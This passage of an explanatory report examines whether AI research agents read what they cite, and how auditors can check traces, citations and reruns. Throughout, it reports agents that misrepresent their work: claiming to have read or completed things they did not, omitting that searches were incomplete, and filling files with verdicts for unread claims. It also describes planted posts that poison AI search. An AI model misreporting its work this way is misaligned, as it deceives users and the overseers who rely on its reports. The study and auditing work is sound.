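| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
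| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

The last column covers only questions the model had answered correctly without the false summary. Adding the summary lowered accuracy by 66 to 88 percentage points for the four models that had done well without it. Accuracy also fell from 70 to 22 percent for a different agent program built on GPT-5.4.

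The agents had usually found some of the evidence against the false answer. In all 100 runs with the false summary, GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one true record as well as the summary. But it made an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1, and it retrieved a complete set of records in 16 runs instead of 45. Early stopping can't explain every error, because in two of the runs the researchers examined closely, the agent gave the false answer after receiving records that refuted it.

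GPT-5.4 was able to use the records. When the researchers put all of them into its context, it answered every question correctly without the false summary and 91 of 100 with the summary included.

Specific instructions helped more than a general one. In the run used for these comparisons, GPT-5.4 answered 12 of 100 questions correctly with the false summary present. A general instruction to verify the evidence raised the score to 28, and two prompts that distinguished summaries from underlying records raised it to 64 and 67. Those prompts were written for this particular trap, so they would probably help less against other kinds of misleading evidence.

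When the false claim appeared in a trade review, GPT-5.4 chose it over the records on 84 percent of the questions it had previously got right. The rate was 83 percent for an official audit report and 54 percent for an anonymous forum post. The forum post also hedged its claim, so the lower rate may be due to the wording as well as the source.

These numbers don't show how often agents reach false conclusions in ordinary use. On the real web, a page that answers a question directly is often right, so trusting it can be a sensible shortcut. In this test, the only page that gave a direct answer was always wrong. When a true report that stated the answer replaced one set of records, GPT-5.4 got 63 questions right instead of 12.

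### Originals and copies on the open web

The best-known test of whether AI search tools cite original articles is now mainly of historical interest. In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address (*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Columbia Journalism Review). They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original in the first three results. The tools answered more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok 3.

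Some tools identified the article but linked to a copy. Perplexity had a partnership with the *Texas Tribune*, but Perplexity Pro cited versions republished on other sites for three of ten excerpts from the newspaper, and the free version cited an unofficial copy for another. In an earlier test, Columbia Journalism Review found that ChatGPT had cited a plagiarised copy of a *New York Times* article.

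A tool may link to a copy only because it can't reach the original. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a *USA Today* article, possibly because *USA Today* blocked ChatGPT's crawler. The published results include examples of republished copies but no total, and the researchers ran each query only once.

An authorised copy normally has the same text as the original, so it supports the same claims. But it can mislead a reader about who did the reporting and may lack later corrections. An agent that finds both versions could also count them as two sources.

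More recent studies measure the quality of cited pages, which is related to, but different from, whether the pages are originals. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored 3,996 pages from 12 systems on eight qualities, including accuracy, the author's accountability and the website's reputation. GPT-5 had the highest overall score and came first on six of the eight qualities. A page could earn top marks for accuracy by citing primary sources, so a good encyclopedia article might score as well as the study it describes. The third-ranked system came from Gensee, a company the paper lists as an author affiliation.

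The search tool matters as well as the model. In a separate experiment by Jin and colleagues, a DeepSeek model without step-by-step reasoning did better with a good search tool than a reasoning model did with a worse one. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that a model's preference for certain sources can completely override the sources' content, and that simple instructions often fail to correct this. Such a preference could help if it favours official records, or do harm if it favours a famous brand over the original document.

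None of these studies measures how often the cited page is the primary source for its claim. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, found no benchmark that checks the whole chain from claim to citation to source passage to source reliability.

The comparison of Microsoft and Alphabet described earlier hints at what such a count might find. The OpenAI agent relied mostly on the companies' own filings, and any two of its reports had an average of 44 percent of their sources in common. Sharma and Suchdev found an overlap of only 5 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. A company publishes few primary financial documents, but many pages repeat their figures, so an agent that cites whatever its search returns can cite a different set each time. Differences in the agents' search tools could also explain this contrast.

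Some cited pages are unlikely to be the original source of any fact. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) examined the sources that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited in answers about politics, health and the environment, and classified about 16 percent as AI-generated. This is a rough estimate because detecting AI-written text is error-prone. AI-generated pages usually contain no new observations, and they may be based on the same pages that the search tool has already found.

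It is also easy to plant a claim on several sites at once. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), researchers invented ten harmless topics and published a post about each on Sohu, YouTube and CSDN. They then put three questions about each topic to ten AI search platforms every day for a week. A topic counted as a success if even one of its 210 answers cited a post or repeated an invented detail. This measure is generous, and the platforms had no genuine sources to cite instead, since nobody else had written about the topics. Results also varied widely by platform. DeepSeek cited none of the topics, while Doubao, Perplexity and Yuanbao cited the most.

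Companies do something similar under the name "generative engine optimization". *GEOHunter* (2026) traces articles from one such operation into the answers of AI search tools. The operators don't need their own websites, because they can publish on platforms that the search tools already treat as reliable. An agent that found three of these articles on three well-known platforms could not tell from the web addresses that they all came from one organisation.

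## Do agents admit what they did not read?

A report can mislead readers about the research behind it even if every fact in it is true. "Deaths hardly changed" is a claim about the heart drug paper, "I read the paper" is a claim about what the agent did with that paper, and "I checked every source" is a claim about all of the agent's work. The table shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false.

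| What the agent did | Claim about the paper | "I read the paper" | "I checked every source" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the number of deaths from a review and never opened the paper | True | False | False |
| Read the paper, but not the news story it also cites | True | True | False |
| Read everything, but misreported the deaths | False | True | True |

Tests of citation support check only whether a source supports a statement, not whether the agent read the source. An agent can imply that it read a document without saying so, because readers tend to take a citation, or a phrase like "confirmed in the company's filing", to mean that it did.

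### When the material is missing

A simple test is to remove the material and see whether the model mentions that it is missing. OpenAI deleted all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. According to *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model still answered confidently 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test closer to a research agent's work, in which the web browsing tool was switched off or returned errors. OpenAI counted a response as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions.

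| Setting | Deceptive responses, o3 | Deceptive responses, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about deleted images | 87% | 9% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Typical ChatGPT conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% |

Both models are long out of date, but OpenAI's method for reducing the rates is still of interest. The company gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some of these tasks had broken browsing tools or missing images, much like the tests, so the improvement may not carry over fully to other kinds of failure. The deception rate fell by 90 percent for deleted images but by only 56 percent in typical conversations.

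Models also invent findings from medical images they never received. CMU Robotics Institute's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* describes a study in which Siddharth Vohra, a master's student, asked popular models about images without providing them. They made up a diagnosis 18 percent of the time, based on the patient's age, gender and race. When a 65-year-old white man asked about a mole, Claude named melanoma in nearly every response.

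OpenAI's later system cards are less informative on this point. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI took anonymised conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply to each, and used automatic labels to look for deception. It plotted the rates but did not give the numbers in the text, and concluded that the release was unlikely to cause a very large increase in misaligned behavior. One behavior it looked for, which it had previously found in GPT-5.1, is called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". In September 2026, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

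A second-hand figure suggests that the problem persists. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay that names Claude as its author, reports that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible coding task in 29 percent of samples in an outside test. The test involved coding, so the rate for unread documents could be quite different.

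### Claims to have searched everything

When an agent searches a large collection, the documents it skips are harder to notice than a missing image. In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) asked agents to find every matching record in collections of legal, medical, programming and fact-checking documents. The full collections ranged from about 4,700 to 291,000 documents, of which roughly 5 percent matched. Each agent did ten tasks ten times, each time with a random half of the collection. Two of the three agents used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the third used Claude Code.

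The researchers then read the final message from each of the 300 runs.

| Agent | Matching documents found | Tokens used, relative to the collection | Said the results might be incomplete | Mentioned only a limit of the method | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (Codex) | 63% | 0.06 | 6 | 0 | 94 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Codex) | 70% | 0.08 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Claude Code) | 82% | 2.56 | 72 | 27 | 1 |

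In 184 of the 200 Codex runs, the agent didn't mention that its search might be incomplete. It did so in 14 of the 20 runs on the task with the largest collection, but in only 2 of the 180 runs on the other nine tasks. In one of those 14 runs, the agent wrote that "only 6,150 of 145,478 records were individually reviewed".

Agents did not consistently disclose more when they had read less. On a task about drug side effects, the Codex agents received most of the text for only about 0.1 percent of the papers, yet they never said that the search might be incomplete.

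The user had asked for every match and would reasonably take a list without a warning to be complete, even though an agent that says nothing about coverage hasn't made a false statement. The prompt told the agents to write a list of records to a file and didn't ask how they had searched. In one task, the Codex agents had less to admit because they had received most of the text of more than 80 percent of the documents.

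Some of the agents' files implied that the agent had read material it hadn't, which is more misleading than not mentioning that material. In one run, GPT-6 Astra had to find claims that the attached evidence refuted. Its log listed 2,467 of the 25,252 claims as reviewed. A program then marked the claims without a verdict as "not refuted" and gave them confidence scores of 72 to 90 percent, based on how many of their words appeared in the evidence. Some of those claims had never been sent to the model. The file therefore had a verdict and a confidence score for every claim, whether or not the model had read it.

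Agents' admissions can also be wrong. In one run, Opus returned 501 computer programs that it thought an online judge had rejected, and wrote that the true number was probably somewhat higher. The answer key had 305, although Zhang and colleagues suspect that the key is wrong about many of the extra programs Opus returned.

The word "I" can be ambiguous in a system of several agents. Opus usually divided the documents among copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5. The Haiku agents received most of the text of 79 percent of the documents, while Opus itself received most of the text of 1 percent. If Opus wrote "I read every document", that could be true of the system but not of Opus.

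### Searching by rule

The Codex agents mostly searched with programs instead of reading. In one task, each record pairs a statement with a passage, and the agent has to find the statements that their passages contradict. On the full collection of 290,956 records, GPT-6.1 Sol worked in four steps:

1. It printed 295 records to see what they looked like.
2. It wrote a program that looked for signs of contradiction, such as negations and conflicting dates or numbers.
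3. It ran the program on every record, read samples of the matches and adjusted the rules.
4. It returned 3,260 records.

About 99 percent of the records never reached the model. It still found 2,057 correct answers, including 1,523 it had never seen, but these were only 18 percent of all the contradictions.

Rules work well when matching documents share recognisable wording. On a task about clinical trial reports, the Codex agents found 78 and 86 percent of the matches, even though they had received most of the text of only 11 to 15 percent of the documents. Rules fail when the answer depends on meaning. For example, one claim swapped two reviewers' ratings. A rule that checked for words missing from the evidence missed the error because both numbers appeared there.

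Searching by rule is also reasonable when the user needs some good examples rather than a complete list. About 65 percent of the records the Codex agents returned were correct, compared with 61 percent for Opus. A user who checks a few results from each agent will find them about equally accurate, so missing records are hard to notice. The user can learn how much is missing only from the agent's account of its search or from the trace.

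Cost does little to justify not reading in this case. The researchers had GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, read every document in one set of half-size collections. It found 81 percent of the matches for $29, while GPT-6.1 Sol found 63 percent for an average of $36. But only 44 percent of the records Luna returned were correct, so someone would have to remove many false matches. It might make sense to have a cheap model read everything and a better one check its matches.

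### The KPMG report

Bad citations also get past the people who publish reports. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) covered a report by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG that, according to the article's headline, was full of AI hallucinations. In the same article, GPTZero warned that citation hallucinations are becoming more common. GPTZero sells software for detecting AI-written text, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

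We can't tell from the failed citations how KPMG made the report, although the headline blames AI. A chatbot could have written references from memory, or a research agent could have found real pages and cited them for the wrong claims. An employee could also have added or changed references afterwards. Each problem needs a different remedy, and only drafts, traces or an account from the people involved could show which occurred. The case is evidence that KPMG failed to check citations before publication, but not of how often research agents skip their sources.

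Such mistakes can be expensive. According to Hetzscholdt's essay, Deloitte repaid the last instalment of a A$440,000 contract, about A$98,000, over a government report.

### Why training might reward a complete-looking answer

A model that is scored only on correct answers has no reason to leave a question blank. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an admission earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *k* points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, then:

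expected score from guessing = *p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *k* points, and admitting ignorance earns 0, a model scores higher on average by guessing when its probability of being right, *p*, is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With no penalty for wrong answers, any chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile. With a 3-point penalty, the model should answer only when it is more than 75 percent sure.

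OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that most scoreboards reward guessing because they rank models by accuracy. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and declined to answer 1 percent. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined 52 percent. o4-mini ranks slightly higher on accuracy, but with one point added for each right answer and one subtracted for each wrong answer, it scores −51 per 100 questions, while GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

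A research agent that writes "I could not open the paper" is doing the equivalent of leaving an answer blank. If it instead fills in the result from memory or a snippet, it will often be right. A grader who sees only the report can't tell whether the agent read the paper, and even one who checks every citation may reward the agent for a source it never read.

The Decoder, a news site, reports that researchers asked GPT-5.1 questions about images without supplying the images. The model scored higher when the prompt didn't mention that the image was missing than when the prompt told it to guess. Training that rewarded only correct answers on such a test could therefore favour answering as though the image were there.

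There is less evidence that training causes this behavior. OpenAI writes that reasoning models "may learn to lie about successfully completing a task" to earn a high reward. OpenAI is in a good position to know, but it is describing a possibility rather than a measured result. The improvement from o3 to GPT-5 fits the explanation, since OpenAI had started rewarding admissions, but the two models also differed in many other ways.

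The best evidence is the *EchoSpec* experiment described earlier, in which an agent became much less likely to decline unanswerable questions after training that rewarded only answers. This evidence is indirect, because declining to answer is not quite the same as admitting to not having read a document.

Rewards are unlikely to be the only cause. OpenAI suggests that models also learn some deception from the text they are first trained on. And if a tool cuts a page short without warning, the model may not detect that anything is missing. That causes the same problem for the reader, but rewarding honesty wouldn't fix it, because the model can't report a gap it hasn't detected.

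### Rules about the word "confirmed"

Developers can also give agents explicit rules about what they may claim. Gao, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *DUET*, produced such rules automatically for an agent that answers financial questions using web searches. The agent started with no instructions, and its prompt developed over repeated rounds:

1. The agent answered several questions.
2. A second agent, the grader, checked the answers against the full text of the pages the first agent had retrieved, then wrote scores and criticisms.
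3. A third agent used this feedback to revise the instructions of either the answering agent or the grader, alternating between them.

All three agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Under the resulting instructions, the answering agent may use words like "confirmed" only for figures it has read in the retrieved text of a primary source. It may say that several sources agree only if more than one retrieved page shows the figure, and it must name those pages. It may write that "all figures are confirmed" only if this is true of every figure its conclusions depend on. Search result titles and pages that failed to load don't count as support for any of these claims.

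An agent can also make the opposite mistake of calling a figure unverified when it appears in a page the agent has already retrieved. The instructions therefore require the agent to check those pages first, relying on their text rather than its memory of the search.

The third agent was told to make only the smallest changes that the evidence supported, so it probably wrote these rules in response to false assurances in earlier answers. However, it could also search the web for good practices and may have found some of the ideas there.

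With the finished prompt, the agent's average score rose from 92.8 to 96.5 out of 100. Two other methods of improving prompts automatically reached 94.0 and 94.4. The scores come from an LLM judge and combine seven qualities, but they don't measure how often the agent falsely claims to have verified something. The prompt also covers planning, calculation and formatting, so the gain can't be attributed to the rule about "confirmed". To measure the rule's effect, one could run the agent with and without it and count how often it writes "confirmed" about a figure that was not in any text it received.

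The grader's instructions show how hard it is to reward honesty without also rewarding incomplete work. Under them, honest caveats about data that nobody has published count as a strength, but an unanswered part of the question counts as a fault even if the agent admits it. An important figure that the agent labels as an estimate counts as a reliability defect, in the same category as one cited to a page the agent never retrieved. A user who needs the figure would probably agree that both answers fall short, but if both receive the same penalty, the agent gains nothing by labelling the estimate.

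## How can an auditor check whether the cited evidence was consulted?

An auditor who has the agent's full trace can see whether the agent opened a source and received the passage it needed. If only the report is available, the auditor can still check whether the source supports the claim, but can do little more than guess what the agent read. Neither record shows whether the source shaped the claim, so the auditor has to change the source and run the agent again to find out.

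### Six steps with a trace

1. List the load-bearing claims, and split any sentence that contains several facts.
2. Match each claim's citation to a page opening in the trace.
3. Look for the relevant passage in the text that reached the model that wrote the claim.
4. Read the passage in the source itself, along with any definitions and qualifications that affect it, and decide whether it supports the claim.
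5. Find out where the source got the fact.
6. Compare what the agent wrote about its reading with the trace.

It is best to finish the list of claims before looking at the trace, to avoid picking ones that are easy to match. Sentences that contain more than one claim should be split, because the claims may come from different pages. For example, "the drug cut deaths and hospital admissions by 30 percent and had few side effects" contains two claims.

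Matching citations to page openings takes care because the same paper can have an abstract page, a PDF and a preprint at different addresses. A script that looks for exact address matches will miss some openings, while one that compares titles may count opening the abstract page as opening the paper. In OpenAI's traces, the auditor also has to check the results of other calls, where Singha Roy and colleagues found most of the page openings.

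A number can appear in the delivered text in another form, so an auditor looking for "50 deaths" among 1,000 patients should also search for "5.0%" and "one in 20". The auditor should also check whether the agent opened the paper before drafting the sentence. If the agent opened it only afterward, the sentence didn't come from that opening, although the agent may have used the paper to check the sentence.

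In the fifth step, the auditor follows the source's references and checks whether the agent opened the document they lead to. If the report presents several sources as agreeing, the auditor also checks whether they share an origin. In the last step, the auditor mostly searches the report and the agent's final message for phrases like "confirmed", "full text" and "reviewed 40 studies".

The auditor should record these results separately for each claim, because a combined score would hide the difference between an agent that misread its sources and one that guessed correctly without opening them.

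### Rules for judging support

Wu and colleagues gave the model that checks citations in CompareDR a useful set of rules for the fourth step:

- Only text from the source itself counts as evidence. Search snippets don't.
- The checker judges the citation and the fact separately. Another source can show that a claim is true, but it can't repair a citation to a page that doesn't support it.
- If the checker can't open a page, the claim has insufficient evidence. The failure doesn't contradict it.
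- If a paragraph has several links, the checker first works out which statement each link belongs to.

In one case, a report described a machine for removing alcohol from wine but cited a study of a different process. The checker noticed the mismatch, and the report's score for evidence on that point fell from 4 to 3 out of 5.

Wu and colleagues found that the checker sometimes broke its rules by lowering a score because a source was inaccessible. The evaluator preferred the same report as a person did 69 times out of 80, both with and without the checks. But that is a crude test, because a few bad citations rarely decide which of two long reports is better.

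CompareDR examines finished reports, so a citation can satisfy all its rules even if the agent never opened the page. An auditor checking what the agent read should also record snippets as delivered, because the agent received that text. A snippet still isn't enough to establish whether the source supports a claim.

### Twenty claims about the heart drug

Suppose an agent writes a report on whether a hospital should prescribe a heart drug. The auditor picks 20 claims that the report's conclusion depends on, each with one citation, and checks them against the agent's trace and the cited sources.

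| What the trace shows | Claims | Text received from the source seems to support the claim | Full source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source never listed | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Snippet only | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Opened, but without the relevant passage | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Relevant passage delivered | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 15 |

One of the two sources that were never listed doesn't exist. The other is a real treatment guideline that supports the claim, and the agent probably got it from its training data.

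Five of the nine snippets seem to support their claims, but one of the five is misleading. It states that patients on the drug spent half as many days in hospital, but the next sentence of the paper limits this to patients over 75. The full sources support the other four of those five claims, as well as three claims whose snippets didn't contain the fact.

In the third row, the agent opened a paper, but the tool cut off the text before the table of side effects. The agent still gave three side-effect rates, two of which were right. In the last row, the agent received the right table six times but once confused the drug group with the placebo group.

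A checker who saw only the report would find that 15 of the 20 citations (75 percent) support their claims. The trace shows that the agent had received supporting text from the cited source for only nine of those 15. It got the other six right some other way, such as from another page, from its training or by a lucky guess. Of all 20 claims, there were only six (30 percent) for which the agent had opened the source and received the relevant passage.

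In the last two steps, the auditor finds that three pages presented in the report as independent support for the 30 percent figure all took it from the trial's abstract, so they count as one source. Also, according to the report, the agent "reviewed the full paper", but the tool had returned only part of it.

The five unsupported claims need correcting. The six correct claims that lacked supporting text from the cited source can stay, but they are a reason to trust the agent less on unchecked claims.

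### How many claims to check

The percentages in the example describe 20 claims that the auditor picked for their importance, so they may not hold for the rest of the report. To estimate a failure rate for all of an agent's claims, the auditor needs a random sample.

Even a perfect result from a small sample is weak evidence. If a share *p* of all claims fail the audit, the chance of finding no failures in *n* random claims is:

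P(no failures) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 30 randomly chosen claims all pass, an auditor can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate among all claims is at most 9.5 percent. Higher rates are ruled out because they would produce a clean sample less than 5 percent of the time. At a 10 percent failure rate, for example, all 30 claims would pass about 4 percent of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042).

| Random claims checked, with no failures | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
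|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If no failures are found, dividing 3 by the number of claims checked gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate. One failure in 30 claims raises the limit to about 15 percent.

The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of the total. If a report has only 60 claims and the auditor checks 30 at random without finding a failure, probably no more than four of the 60 (about 7 percent) are wrong.

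It also assumes that failures are independent, which is often false within one report. As the counts for Luna showed, an agent may open several cited pages for one report and none for the next. An auditor judging an agent in general will therefore learn more from checking one claim in each of 30 reports than from checking 30 claims in one report.

### What the logs contain

Whether an outsider can follow the six steps depends on which records the company provides. The table is based on the companies' documentation from 2025 and 2026, which they revise often.

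| Interface | What an auditor can see | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI web search | Searches, page openings, searches within pages, and the addresses of all pages retrieved | The text of opened pages |
| Anthropic web search | Results and citations, with up to 150 characters of cited text | The rest of the text, which is encrypted |
| Anthropic web fetch | The address, the time and the fetched text | Which parts reached the model, if code filtered the page |
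| Gemini Deep Research | A list of steps and optional summaries of the model's thinking | Possibly the pages opened |

OpenAI's guide to web search doesn't describe a way to get the text of an opened page. Developers can request extra fields, including search results, but OpenAI encrypts the model reasoning it returns, so an auditor can't read it. A trace from this interface is therefore usually enough for the second step but often not for the third.

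Anthropic's fetch tool is better for auditing than its search tool, which quotes at most 150 characters per citation, or about 25 words. If the developer turns on citations, the fetch tool also gives the exact position of each cited passage in the fetched text. For a PDF, it returns the file itself, so the auditor can read the document but may not see how well the tool extracted its text.

Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* guide describes a list of steps, but Singha Roy and colleagues obtained only the final report and its links from that agent. It is unclear whether the steps would show which pages the agent opened.

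People who use these agents through an app usually see even less. Zhan and colleagues had to reconstruct the traces of commercial agents from what their websites displayed, because the companies didn't offer affordable access to structured logs. Grok's website didn't show the planning stage.

Auditors should save the records promptly. OpenAI says its interface keeps stored responses for 30 days, but the background mode it recommends for long research tasks keeps response data for about ten minutes.

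### Letting a model read the trace

Checking a long trace by hand is slow. *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) automates the check with two agents built on different models. One agent, the Analyzer, goes through the trace in segments and answers 22 questions, including whether the research agent read a source itself or only a snippet or abstract. For each use of a source, the Analyzer has to copy the source's own words from the trace, or leave the field empty if they aren't there.

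The other agent, the Verifier, checks each suspected violation and then reads the whole trace for anything the Analyzer missed. An auditing agent could skip evidence just as a research agent can, so an ordinary program makes sure the Analyzer goes through every segment and answers every question.

Seventeen AI researchers marked violations in 60 traces, which averaged 797 steps. RIDAR found 83.3 percent of the violations they marked, and 87.1 percent of the violations it reported matched one of theirs. The F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 85.2 percent. When GPT-5.6 Luna replaced the larger GPT-5.6 Sol as the Verifier, RIDAR found only about 54 percent of the violations.

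The score doesn't show how well RIDAR detects whether an agent read a source. It covers 14 kinds of violation, including made-up results and tampering with the scoring program, but citing an unread source isn't one of them. The closest is calling an idea new without having read the most similar earlier work, and reading only a snippet or abstract doesn't count. Whether an agent opened a page may be easier to judge than most of these violations, but the study doesn't report a separate score for it.

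Siow and colleagues then ran RIDAR on 300 new traces. Of the runs that carried out a whole research project, 76.1 percent had at least one citation problem, such as wrong publication details or a source that didn't support the claim. These projects involved machine-learning experiments as well as reading, so the rate may not apply to ordinary web research.

An audit can also happen before the user receives the report. In another version of RIDAR, the Analyzer follows the agent as it works and sends it corrections, and the agent can't finish until the Analyzer has reviewed the remaining steps. This reduced the average number of violations left at the end from 14.9 to 9.4. Citation problems were among those that fell the most.

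In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) measured how much a trace helps an auditor. They took 50 claims from a research agent's report, altered 25 to make the results look better, and asked a model to find the altered ones. Its F1 score was 0.965 with the trace and 0.268 with only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so without the trace the model probably flagged far too few.

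The altered claims concerned data analysis rather than reading, and they were designed to contradict the trace, which made the trace especially useful. How the trace was organised also mattered. In another system's trace, the evidence that a report had dropped an important warning was scattered across several experiments, and all three auditors missed it.

### Checking a report without a trace

An auditor who has only the report can still look for signs of what the agent read. An automated link check can rule out invented pages, but the report's wording and details are more useful clues.

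| Clue | What it suggests | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| An exact quotation from deep inside the document | The agent received that passage | A snippet or another page quoted it, or the model learned it in training |
| A detail that appears only in the full document | The agent received the full document | A copy or summary elsewhere includes it, or the model learned it in training |
| A mistake that also appears in a summary | The agent relied on the summary | Both made the same mistake independently |

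An auditor can easily check an exact quotation by searching for it in the document. A quotation that isn't there is a serious error, but it doesn't prove that the agent never opened the document, because models can misquote text they have received.

Before treating a detail as evidence that the agent read the source, the auditor should check that the detail is missing from the abstract, the press release and the main news stories. In the heart drug example, the 48 deaths in the drug group would be a good choice, because the abstract gives only the combined result. This test works best for documents published after the model's training ended, since the model can't have memorised them.

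Mistakes that a report shares with a secondary source suggest that the agent used that source, just as repeated misprints in a reference suggest that people copied it. If a report cites the paper but repeats a newspaper's unusual misspelling of the lead researcher's name, the agent very likely used the newspaper. A mistake that is easy to make independently, such as leaving out "and hospital admissions", would be much weaker evidence.

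A calculation shows how little one clue may prove. Suppose an agent opened a quarter of the documents it cites. Details from deep inside the document appear in 80 percent of its claims about documents it opened and in 20 percent of its claims about the rest. If a claim contains such a detail, the chance that the agent opened the document is:

(0.25 × 0.8) ÷ (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 57%

The clue raises the probability from 25 to 57 percent, which is useful but far from proof. Several clues together are stronger, as long as they couldn't all have come from the same summary.

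Asking the agent whether it read the document doesn't help much, because the auditor would still need a trace to check the answer.

### Running the agent again with a changed source

An auditor who can rerun the agent can test whether a claim depends on its source by changing a fact in the source and checking whether the claim changes too. This differs from the planting test described earlier, which checks whether a citation moves when matching words appear elsewhere.

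Suppose the report gives 48 deaths in the drug group and cites the paper. The auditor takes these steps:

1. Make a private copy of the paper and change 48 to 41 throughout, along with any totals or percentages calculated from it.
2. Run the agent ten times with the edited copy and ten times with the original, keeping everything else the same.
3. Count the reports in each group that give 41 deaths.

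The measure of dependence is:

P(report gives 41 | edited paper) − P(report gives 41 | original paper)

If seven of the ten reports based on the edited paper give the edited figure, 41, and none of the ten based on the original do, the difference is 70 percentage points. If the edit had no effect, all seven would fall in the edited group only about once in 650 times. The traces may explain the other three reports. An agent that still gives the original figure, 48, may have remembered it or found it on another page.

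To avoid the problems Abbas and colleagues ran into, described earlier, an auditor should edit every mention of the number and keep the change fairly small.

The auditor could instead block the source, rerun the agent, and see whether the claim disappears. OpenAI's search tool lets developers block up to 100 websites, and Anthropic's fetch tool also lets them block websites. This is easier than editing a paper, but the result is harder to interpret because copies on other sites remain available. If the claim still appears, the agent may nevertheless have taken it from the cited source the first time.

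Removal tests also need many runs. Suppose nine of ten reports make the claim when the source is available, and six of ten do when it isn't. If removing the source had no effect, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur by chance about 15 percent of the time. The unedited runs show how much the agent's reports vary when nothing is removed.

The auditor needs control over the agent's tools to deliver the edited paper. OpenAI's guide for its older deep research models explains how developers can connect their own server, with one tool for searching and another for fetching documents. The guide presents this as a way to use private data, but an auditor could use the server to supply the edited paper and record the exact text it returned. The auditor would have to turn off ordinary web search, or the agent might find the original.

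A private server also keeps the false number off the public web. An auditor who edits a live test page instead has to make sure the agent isn't reading an old stored copy. Newer versions of Anthropic's fetch tool have a setting for bypassing stored copies.

### What an audit can't show

Finding a passage in the text delivered to an agent doesn't prove that the agent used it. Zhan and colleagues grouped by topic the passages that six research agents had retrieved, then looked at the most relevant quarter of the groups. They counted a group as unused if the checker hadn't relied on any of its passages to verify a claim. By that measure, the agents left most of these groups unused, including 84 percent of the small ones and 74 percent of the large ones. Some of this is harmless, since an agent doesn't need every passage that repeats a fact.

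Counts of opened pages would also become less informative if developers started rewarding agents for them. An agent could open every page it cites just before finishing and ignore the text. The result might resemble that of Li and Zhao's read-first rule, which produced many more calls to open papers but no more correct answers. An auditor can catch the crudest version by checking whether the agent opened the page before or after it wrote the claim.

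Rerunning the agent avoids both problems, but it tests new runs rather than the one that produced the report. Even if the claim changes to match the edited source in seven out of ten reruns, the original run could have been like the other three.

Finally, the visible trace may be incomplete. A missing entry is good evidence that the agent didn't open a page only if the log records every opening, and outsiders usually have to rely on the company's assurance that it does. OpenAI's guide describes a smaller gap in its records. The record of a search usually includes the query, but not always. If the log might be incomplete, the auditor should write "no recorded opening" instead of "not opened".
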